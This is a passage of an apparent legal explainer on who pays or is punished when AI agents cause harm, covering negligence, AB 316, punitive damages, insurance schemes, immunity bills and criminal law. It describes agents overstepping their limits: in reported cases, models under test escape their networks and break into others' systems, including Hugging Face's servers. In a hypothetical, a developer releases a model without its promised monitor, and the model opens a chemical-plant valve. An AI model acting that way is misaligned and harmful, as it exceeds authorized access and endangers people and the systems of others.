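Soon after California filed its lawsuit, IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on either claim. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, a Reuters story in The Standard that mentions no ruling. OpenAI's first formal response could be a demurrer, a motion arguing that the state should lose even if everything it alleges is true. A ruling on that motion could settle whether public nuisance can cover the testing of AI models, but it wouldn't decide whether OpenAI did what Bonta alleges.

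## Private lawsuits for damages

If California wins its case against OpenAI, the civil penalties will go to the government. A company that paid to repair its systems after an attack by OpenAI's agents would have to bring its own lawsuit to get that money back.

SB 53 doesn't give victims a right to sue, but they can still sue under the general rules that apply to careless drivers and builders. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes such suits as a key route to redress while federal AI legislation moves slowly. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes harm.

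### Proving negligence

Suppose that during Larkfield's 30 unmonitored days, a customer spends three days directing the model in an attack on a chemical plant. The model opens a valve, and the escaping gas seriously injures 400 people, including Pruitt, a bus driver who lives nearby.

Pruitt would probably sue Larkfield for negligence. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the failure caused the injury.

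Duty is usually simple, because California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. Here, though, a criminal carried out the attack, and people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. They may have one if they helped create the danger. Larkfield was running the model on its own servers and could have stopped it at any time. It might compare itself to a shop that sold a burglar a hammer, but the shop has no control over the hammer after the sale.

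Pruitt can use Larkfield's own framework to prove that the company was careless. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court held that jurors may treat an organization's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a company can promise more than reasonable care requires. Larkfield could argue that its other safeguards were enough, but it would have to explain why it promised monitoring from the first day.

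The false statement that monitoring was in place also helps Pruitt's case. It suggests that Larkfield knew people cared about monitoring, and it may show that nobody checked the system before the launch. Pruitt never read the statement, so she can't say it misled her. If the plant's owner read it and canceled its own security monitoring as a result, the owner might have a separate claim for misrepresentation.

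Causation may be the hardest step. Pruitt has to show that the monitor would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If tests show it catches 9 out of 10 attacks like this one, she should succeed. If it catches only 4 out of 10, she would probably lose completely on this point, even though Larkfield took away a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack. The attacker's crime doesn't necessarily protect Larkfield, because courts can hold a careless defendant responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, and Larkfield had promised to watch for this sort of misuse.

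The monitor might not have flagged a legitimate security test, so the worker whose wrist was broken by the conveyor belt would do better to argue that Larkfield released a model that couldn't stay inside the network it was supposed to test.

Pruitt can recover compensation for her medical bills, lost wages and pain. A café that only lost a week's customers during the evacuation probably can't recover anything. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover purely financial losses after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. After a catastrophe, such losses could be a large share of the total.

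### Other defendants and other claims

Victims may also be able to sue the company that deployed an agent or the company whose systems it entered, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Pruitt might sue the plant's owner for leaving a dangerous valve accessible to a hacker. In California, a careless defendant can owe all of a victim's economic losses but only its own share of the compensation for pain. The rule on economic losses helps Pruitt because the hacker probably has no money.

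She could also argue that the model was a defective product. For some defects, she then wouldn't have to prove that Larkfield was careless. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a court let a product liability claim go forward against the developer of a chatbot. That ruling came at an early stage of the case and didn't establish that every AI model is a product.

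The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but it requires proof of intent. According to Minnesota Lawyer, no court has decided how to find intent when a program, rather than a person, causes the intrusion. A negligence claim avoids that difficulty because the court examines how careful the company was.

### When breaking a safety law proves carelessness

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code could make it easier to prove that Larkfield was careless. Lawyers call the doctrine negligence per se. A court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if:

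- it violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation caused the death or injury;
- the statute was designed to prevent that kind of occurrence;
- the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect.

SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow its framework, so launching without the monitor violated the statute as well as Larkfield's promise. If the monitor would have stopped the attack, Pruitt also meets the causation condition.

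The statute's purpose is harder to establish. Larkfield would argue that SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and that its definition of a model-driven cyberattack excludes an attack that a human supervises step by step. The worker with the broken wrist would face a simpler objection, since one injury is far below the threshold of more than 50 people. Both plaintiffs could reply that legislators required developers to follow their whole framework and to report a loss of control that injures even one person. The judge, not the jury, decides what the statute was designed to prevent, and no published decision yet applies section 669 to SB 53.

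Even if the presumption applies, Larkfield can rebut it by showing that it acted as a sensible company trying to obey the law would have. It might be enough to show that Larkfield reasonably checked a dashboard that turned out to be faulty. But an email in which Moss approves the launch knowing that the monitor is off would make that defense very difficult.

The doctrine also doesn't create a new right to sue. It helps someone who already has a negligence claim prove one part of it. Not every breach helps a plaintiff. Larkfield's late incident report, for example, can't have caused the worker's injury, because he was already hurt.

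### Blaming the model

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It bars the defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Larkfield therefore could not defend itself by telling the jury that nobody at the company chose the chemical plant's valve and that the model found and opened it on its own.

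AB 316 doesn't make Larkfield automatically liable. A defendant can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. An opinion piece in Common Dreams that favors prosecuting AI executives also notes that the law keeps these defenses. Larkfield could argue that the monitor wouldn't have caught the attack, or that the plant's owner should have changed a default password.

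Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. A lawyer who can't argue that the model acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and the two arguments overlap heavily when a model surprises its developer. A judge would have to let Larkfield present test results showing that the model had never opened a valve, while barring the company from arguing that the model was an independent wrongdoer. Pruitt could answer that Larkfield only needed to foresee that its model might attack industrial equipment, not that it would open this particular valve.

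AB 316 therefore bars one excuse but does not settle who was careless. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official whom Keith quotes, describes the usual legal focus this way: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

### Punitive damages and what the company knew

Pruitt can win compensation without proving that anyone at Larkfield knew the monitor was off. For punitive damages, section 3294 of California's Civil Code sets a higher standard of proof, requiring clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

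Malice includes conduct intended to injure someone and despicable conduct by a person who willfully and consciously disregards other people's safety. Oppression means despicable conduct that knowingly subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship. Fraud requires intentional deception meant to injure someone or take away their property or rights.

Moss's knowledge of the breach isn't enough to prove malice. If he knew the monitor was off but honestly thought the other safeguards would stop every attack, he didn't consciously disregard the danger. If a safety engineer had warned him that the model could injure people at a factory, and he replied that the launch date mattered more, Pruitt would have a serious case. A 70 percent likelihood that Moss understood the danger would satisfy the ordinary civil standard of proof but probably not the standard for punitive damages.

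She must also connect that state of mind to someone senior. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved the misconduct, or knowingly kept a dangerous employee. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), California's Supreme Court defined managing agents as people with substantial authority over corporate policy. Moss probably qualifies if he decides which safeguards a launch requires. A junior engineer who hides the problem from him doesn't qualify, although the law may attribute the engineer's knowledge to the company for other purposes.

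### How large punitive damages can be

Suppose Larkfield owes the 400 victims $200 million in compensation, an average of $500,000 each. If the jury awards punitive damages at a ratio of 4 to 1, the company owes another $800 million:

- punitive damages: 4 × $200 million = $800 million;
- total: $200 million + $800 million = $1 billion.

The US Constitution limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, leaving him with a judgment far above his coverage. Utah's highest court allowed $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court held that the award violated due process and that few awards with a ratio of 10 to 1 or more would satisfy it. The Court added that even 4 to 1 might be close to the limit, and that the limit might be 1 to 1 when compensation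 is already large.

| Ratio | Punitive damages | Total Larkfield owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $200 million | $400 million |
| 4 to 1 | $800 million | $1 billion |
| 9 to 1 | $1.8 billion | $2 billion |

Larkfield would argue for the first row because $200 million is a large compensatory award. It could add that courts compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $2 million for the missing monitor and the false claim, so an $800 million punitive award would be 400 times that amount. The low cap on state penalties could therefore also help Larkfield reduce the punitive damages it owes its victims.

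Pruitt's lawyers would reply that courts give the most weight to how reprehensible the conduct was, and that endangering a town to protect a launch date is very reprehensible. Larkfield's wealth also matters, because California's appeals courts have often been reluctant to allow punitive damages above about 10 percent of a defendant's net worth. If Larkfield is worth $5 billion, that rule of thumb would suggest a limit of about $500 million.

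Even the $1 billion total might not deter the launch. If going without the monitor for 30 days adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident like this, the expected cost is $1 million, while launching early earns Larkfield $30 million.

### When the company can't pay, or nobody is hurt

Damages work even less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield, worth $5 billion, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Society's expected loss and the company's own are very different:

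- society: 1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year;
- Larkfield: 1/10,000 × $5 billion = $500,000 a year.

A precaution that costs $2 million a year and removes the risk is clearly worth buying for society, but it would cost Larkfield four times as much as it saves the company. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, and raising the damages doesn't change its incentives. The victims would also receive at most 5 cents for every dollar they lost.

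Near misses create a different gap. If the model had reached the valve and a plant worker had pulled out a cable in time, Pruitt would have had no injury and no claim. The plant might recover the cost of inspecting its equipment. The state could still seek its civil penalty, but only up to $1 million per violation. The threat of damages would also fail to deter a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone who could sue.

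### Using small accidents to charge for large risks

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around these gaps in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would increase punitive damages after a smaller accident to account for the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct risked. The company would pay while it still had money and victims could still sue. Weil wouldn't require proof of malice or recklessness for these damages.

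Suppose a weakness in Larkfield's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but nobody could collect $10 trillion afterward. The same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small accident that leads to $20 million in compensation. To make Larkfield pay for the larger risk, a court would set punitive damages at:

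$100 million ÷ 1/10 = $1 billion per small accident

Larkfield would then pay an average of $100 million a year in punitive damages, equal to the expected loss from the disaster. It would have a financial reason to fix the weakness if a repair cost less than that.

The idea has more support in economics than in current law. A $1 billion punitive award on top of $20 million in compensation, a ratio of 50 to 1, would probably fail the test in *State Farm*. Courts may consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) the US Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the case. California would also have to change its requirement of malice, oppression or fraud, but that wouldn't remove the constitutional limits.

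The calculation also depends heavily on a guess about the chance of disaster. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, the right award is $100 million, but if it is 1 in 10,000, the award should be $10 billion. The method also works only if the weakness causes smaller accidents first. If a model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, no court can charge for the risk beforehand.

### The nuclear model

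Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, since an accident could cost far more than the reactor's operator owned. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each American nuclear plant now buys about $500 million in private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators share the excess, up to a combined limit of roughly $16 billion.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes adapting this system to frontier AI, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability to outsiders would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so only the developer would owe them damages, and it would be capped. The developer would have to carry insurance for it.

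If the chemical plant attack qualified, Pruitt could collect from the insurer without finding out what Moss knew or whether other safeguards were adequate. Larkfield could keep only a few defenses, such as proof that Pruitt had wrongfully caused the accident herself.

In response to the concern that a cap would reward recklessness, Trout argues that insolvency already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would improve on the current position. If Larkfield is worth $5 billion and has to carry $20 billion in insurance, the victims of a $100 billion disaster could collect far more than they can now. They would still be at least $75 billion short, even if they could also take everything the company owned. Trout suggests that government insurance could cover losses too large for the private market.

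Exclusive liability is more debatable. It keeps lawsuits simple and insurance cheaper, and developers can often reduce the danger more easily than their customers can. But it would also protect a chemical plant from victims' claims even if the plant had left its valve open to hackers. The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill (2026) would instead let victims hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each company's share depending on its contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

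The nuclear precedent is encouraging but limited. Trout calls it successful, and American insurers paid about $71 million in claims after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That is far below today's limit, so the system remains untested by a catastrophe. The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima accident has cost well over $100 billion, many times what the American system would pay.

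The United States also has more than 90 reactors to share the cost of an accident. If only five frontier developers took part, each would have to contribute more than $3 billion to reach $16 billion. A startup with little revenue couldn't do that, and one disaster might bankrupt several companies at once.

### What insurers could and couldn't enforce

Mandatory insurance without the rest of the nuclear model would also give victims a source of compensation. It might prevent accidents too, because an insurer that has to pay for damage has a reason to check for a missing monitor beforehand.

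Under the earlier estimates, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would raise Larkfield's yearly premium from $100,000 to $1 million if the company ran the model without the monitor. If monitoring costs $200,000, Larkfield would save money by buying the monitor. The company would have to consider the risk of a disaster every year, even if its managers were sure that one would never happen.

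But 30 days at the higher premium would cost only about $74,000 more, and launching early earns $30 million, so the higher premium wouldn't stop the launch. To stop it, the insurer would have to refuse coverage until the monitor worked, and the law would have to forbid the company from operating without coverage.

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' inspections, conditions and research outweigh this effect. Critics he cites have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. An insurer that wanted Larkfield's business might accept a screenshot of the monitor without asking for anything else.

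Trout therefore favors a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. One specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover them. This insurer would have less reason to compete by lowering its standards, and each developer would pay for the others' mistakes. Trout would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, since that would mostly move money between the developer's own accounts. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks but reports that it didn't fund the research.

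The nuclear industry offers some support. Its insurer sends engineers to inspect plants, and operators belong to a separate body that does its own inspections. In one case, that body helped force out a utility's chief executive by showing his board and the federal regulator the warnings he had ignored. A similar body for AI would be valuable, but a single insurer owned by the industry could also set lax standards, so the government would have to supervise it.

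Mandatory insurance wouldn't fix Weil's plan either. California's Supreme Court held in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999) that public policy prevents companies from passing punitive damages on to their insurers. If courts used punitive damages to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe, the companies would have to pay with their own money unless legislators changed that rule.

### Federal bills that would make suing easier

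On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, meaning she was seeking comments before introducing a bill. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

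The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals sue under federal law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express promise, and in some cases could be strictly liable. To prove a defective design, Pruitt would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, and a model with its monitor switched on looks like one. A company that merely deployed the system could often be dismissed from the lawsuit if the developer was solvent and could be sued. The bill would also apply to some harms from before it became law, which could lead to a constitutional challenge.

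Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is constructive knowledge, so Larkfield couldn't avoid liability by not reading its test results.

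The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) opposes new private rights to sue over AI, arguing that they mostly make money for lawyers and that injured people already have good remedies. This objection is strong against a law that would let any customer sue over a late report that hurt nobody, but weaker against a bill for people harmed by an AI agent, because courts haven't settled basic questions about who owes them compensation.

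These bills have little time left in the current Congress, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They are preparing legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto any bills they pass.

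### The Illinois bill that would have protected developers

Some proposals would instead give companies immunity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a possible reward for outside audits and openness. A company that doesn't fear lawsuits may share more about what went wrong. The federal RISE Act would offer limited immunity for errors involving doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI products in their work. The bill, as posted on congress.wiki, wouldn't block state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

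Illinois considered much broader protection in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

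Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Its liability protection covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstates the protection, since reckless developers would still have been liable, but the bill would have blocked ordinary negligence claims after the worst accidents.

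Under SB 3444, Pruitt and her 399 neighbors could have recovered damages from Larkfield only if they proved recklessness or intent. What Moss knew would have decided whether they received any compensation, not just punitive damages. If the gas had injured only 99 people, the shield wouldn't have applied, and they could have sued for ordinary negligence. A company would therefore have faced a lower risk of liability for a larger accident than for a smaller one.

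A developer would have given little in return for immunity. Publishing a protocol doesn't prove that it is adequate, and the separate Illinois law that passed, SB 315, will require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports anyway. Immunity might be fairer if a company first had to pass a demanding audit and buy insurance that paid victims regardless of fault.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action the Illinois General Assembly lists for the bill.

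## When the same conduct is a crime

In a criminal court, what Moss knew could decide whether he goes to prison.

Since SB 53 creates no crime for developers, the most likely charge is fraud. Larkfield told customers that its monitor was running, and some may have paid for the model because of that claim. Federal wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, but the prosecutor would have to prove a deliberate scheme to get money or property by deception. An employee who copied the claim from an old report had no such scheme.

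Hiding an incident from investigators can also be a crime. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation. Moss could face a similar charge if he withheld the incident report to mislead federal investigators during an ongoing investigation.

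California has a closer match in section 387 of its Penal Code. A manager who actually knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice must warn the affected employees and the state's workplace safety agency in writing, usually within 15 days. Managers who knowingly fail to do so can go to prison. But the danger must be one that a government agency regulates and must carry a substantial probability of death or serious injury, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster probably isn't enough.

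### What changes in a criminal case

A crime normally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains. Under SB 53's penalty clause, the attorney general has to prove only the act.

| | Civil penalty under SB 53 | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must prove | The breach, as more likely than not | The act and the required mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt |
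| Who can face punishment | The large developer | The company and individual people |
| What a court can impose | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, probation, restitution and, for individuals, prison |
| Deadline for starting the case | Probably one year | Usually five years for a federal crime |

California's default deadline for suing over a statutory penalty owed to the state is one year. If that deadline applies to SB 53, a company that hid a breach for 13 months might escape the penalty, though the state would have four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

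In federal court, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If Moss commits fraud to protect the launch, Larkfield has committed fraud too. To convict the chief executive as well, a prosecutor normally has to show that she took part in the crime, ordered it or helped with it.

Food and drug law contains an exception. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found rodents in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. Acme's president had told his subordinates to fix the problem and thought they were doing so. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction anyway, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. His fine was $250. After a 2010 salmonella outbreak, a judge sentenced two egg producers to three months in jail each under the same doctrine.

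If an AI law adopted that rule, Larkfield's chief executive could be guilty even if she never learned that the monitor was off. This would give her a strong reason to ask whether it was on. But a long prison sentence would be very hard to justify if she had asked and received a false answer.

A criminal case can also slow down a civil one. Once prosecutors start investigating Moss, he can refuse to answer questions in the state's civil case, and a judge may pause that case until the prosecution ends. The company has no right to silence, so it still has to hand over its records.

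### When a civil penalty counts as punishment

A company facing a large civil penalty might argue that the penalty is in effect criminal. If a court agreed, the state would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and the constitutional ban on double jeopardy would stop the state from punishing the company again for the same offense.

The leading case, *Hudson v. United States* (1997), involved two small banks in Oklahoma. A federal regulator concluded that their chairman, John Hudson, had used loans to other people for his own benefit. He and two colleagues agreed to pay penalties of between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking. Three years later, prosecutors indicted them over the same loans. The bankers argued that the government had already punished them.

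The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution. A judge starts with what the legislature called the penalty. If the label is civil, only "the clearest proof" that the penalty is punitive in purpose or effect can turn it into a criminal one. The Court listed seven considerations:

- whether it physically or otherwise restrains the person;
- whether history treats it as punishment;
- whether it applies only to people with a guilty state of mind;
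- whether it serves retribution and deterrence;
- whether the conduct is already a crime;
- whether it has some other purpose;
- whether it is excessive for that purpose.

SB 53's penalty would easily pass this test because it is a capped sum of money that a company can owe without knowing about the breach. Larkfield would have had a slightly stronger argument under the July 2025 draft, whose higher tiers required a knowing violation. But knowledge is only one of seven considerations, and many civil statutes already impose larger penalties for deliberate breaches.

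The bankers also pointed out that the regulator had considered their good faith when it set the penalty amounts. The Court found this irrelevant because the statute allowed a penalty with or without good faith. A California judge setting Larkfield's penalty can therefore consider what Moss knew without turning the case into a criminal trial.

A company that won this argument in California could still face federal charges. State and federal governments count as separate sovereigns, so punishment by one doesn't prevent prosecution by the other.

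### Two crimes that depend on knowledge

Congress has already made knowing endangerment a crime in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. Under 42 U.S.C. 6928(e), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly handled waste in a way the act forbids and knew at the time that doing so put another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury. They don't have to prove that anyone was hurt. An individual can go to prison for up to 15 years.

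Allan Elias owned a fertilizer company in Idaho. In 1996 he sent workers without proper safety equipment into a tank that contained cyanide waste, and one of them, Scott Dominguez, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years.

The act defines knowledge of danger as awareness or belief that one's conduct is substantially certain to cause it. The danger must be substantially certain but the injury need not be, so Elias could have been guilty even if he expected Dominguez to climb out alive.

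If Congress copied this crime into an AI law, Moss would probably be innocent on the ordinary facts. He knew the monitor was off, but a small chance of a cyberattack sometime that year is hard to describe as imminent danger. His conduct would fit the crime well if an engineer told him a customer was using the model to open valves at a chemical plant, and he left it running because shutting it down would embarrass the company.

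The act also settles two of the disputes over what Larkfield knew. It separately requires that the defendant know about the danger, which makes clear that "knowing" covers the risk as well as the breach. It also bars courts from attributing other people's knowledge to an individual defendant, so prosecutors can't combine what an engineer, a tester and an analyst knew and attribute it all to Moss. They can, however, use evidence that he took steps to shield himself from information to show that he knew.

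Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 creates a narrower crime, false certification. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that the company's periodic financial reports follow the reporting rules and fairly present its finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet those standards commits a crime. One who does so willfully faces a higher maximum fine and a longer maximum prison term.

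If courts follow the usual meaning of the two words, the lower tier covers an officer who signs a report she knows is false, and the higher tier also requires proof that she knew signing it was unlawful. The distinction is a little strange, because it is hard to imagine an officer who knowingly signs a false report without realizing that this is wrong.

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act's certification rules. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and several testified against him. The jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, an Alabama judge in a civil case brought for shareholders found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The claims weren't identical, but the two results show how much easier it can be to prove in civil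 court what an executive knew.

A similar certificate could work for AI safeguards. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive had to sign a statement every quarter that each safeguard promised in the framework was running. She would probably refuse to sign until Moss had given her the same assurance in writing, and he would want one from the engineer who ran the monitor. The company could no longer say that nobody had put the facts together, because the certificate would require somebody to.

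### The San Bruno pipeline explosion

On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The company then faced both a regulatory penalty and a prosecution over the same pipeline system.

California's utility regulator penalized PG&E in April 2015. A federal jury convicted the company in August 2016 of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the accident investigation, and in January 2017 the judge imposed the largest fine available for the six counts. The regulator had finished 21 months earlier and made PG&E pay far more, much of it through safety improvements that the company couldn't charge to its customers.

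The criminal fine could have been much larger. Federal law lets a court fine a defendant up to twice what it gained from the crime or twice what its victims lost. Prosecutors first sought such a fine but dropped the request while the jury was deliberating. They would have had to prove the gain or loss to the jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

The same rule would matter to Larkfield if prosecutors proved a federal crime. Launching early earned the company $30 million, so the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $2 million under SB 53 for the missing monitor and the false claim. If prosecutors had a 1 in 4 chance of catching and convicting the company, the average fine would be:

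1/4 × $60 million = $15 million

That is still only half of what Larkfield gained.

The conviction did give the court some control over PG&E. The judge put the company on probation, appointed an outside monitor and made it advertise its crimes on television. Prosecutors charged no individual. In 2020, while still on probation, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started, and again nobody went to prison. This history is some evidence against convicting a company without charging its managers, though one company's record can't prove that corporate convictions don't work.

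### When no person meant to break in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the main federal law against hacking. Its basic offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. If a Larkfield employee had deliberately broken into the supplier's network and taken files, prosecutors would have a simple case. But nobody told the model to break in, and it did so while testing a different network for a customer.

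Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, described the difference at a Senate hearing in September. If the reports on the Hugging Face attack said "OpenAI employee" wherever they say "AI agent", he argued, they would read like an indictment with a confession inside. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports his testimony. A company is guilty of crimes its employees intend on its behalf, but a model isn't an employee. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

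The law usually treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that this hurts companies in civil cases, because they can't disown what their tool did. The same rule can help them in a criminal case. Someone who steers a drone through a window to steal a necklace is guilty of burglary. If his drone malfunctions and flies through the window, he may have to pay for the glass, but he isn't a burglar. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) similarly summarizes a federal appeals court's view that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, but the person behind it might.

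Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge for these attacks under current law.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) argues that one part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B), already has a recklessness standard, and that a company could be exposed if it deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But the section applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. OpenAI's decision to test models with weaker safeguards might show that it was reckless about the damage they could cause, but not that it intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

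Repeated attacks may make ignorance harder to claim. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an escape can say it didn't know its agents could do this. That is right about the general danger. It doesn't follow that a company knows about the next break-in, as some arithmetic can show. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tests ends with an agent escaping and attacking somebody, and a company runs 10,000 independent tests. The chance that none of them ends that way is:

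0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

Larkfield can be practically certain that an attack will happen without knowing which test will cause it or who the victim will be. A prosecutor could call that knowledge under the Model Penal Code's definition. Larkfield could reply that a delivery firm with 10,000 drivers is just as certain that one of them will speed this year, and nobody would say the firm knowingly speeds. The prosecutor's argument also fails to satisfy the CFAA, because Congress changed the mental state for its basic offense from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, largely to spare people who entered a system by mistake.

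Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case would need at least recklessness, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur. His definition is stricter than usual, since lawyers generally treat near certainty as knowledge. Under the usual definition, a company that had seen three escapes and changed nothing would be at serious risk of being found reckless, but the CFAA doesn't make reckless access a crime.

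Federal investigators don't seem eager to test the law either. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone in AI who breaks criminal law (Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026). Neither statement suggests plans to prosecute a developer whose test went wrong.

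The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under a similar law, California's computer crime statute, which lets some victims bring civil claims. It is also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, which will help the nonprofit, but Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws of this kind generally require knowing or intentional conduct even in a civil suit.

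### What the AI bills would make criminal

Legislators have proposed several new crimes, which differ most in what the defendant must have known or intended.

| Proposal | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 version | Falsely certifying that a model is safe | Knowing that the statement is false | 4 years, under California's perjury law |
| FRONTIER Act | Violating an emergency order | Willful | 10 years |
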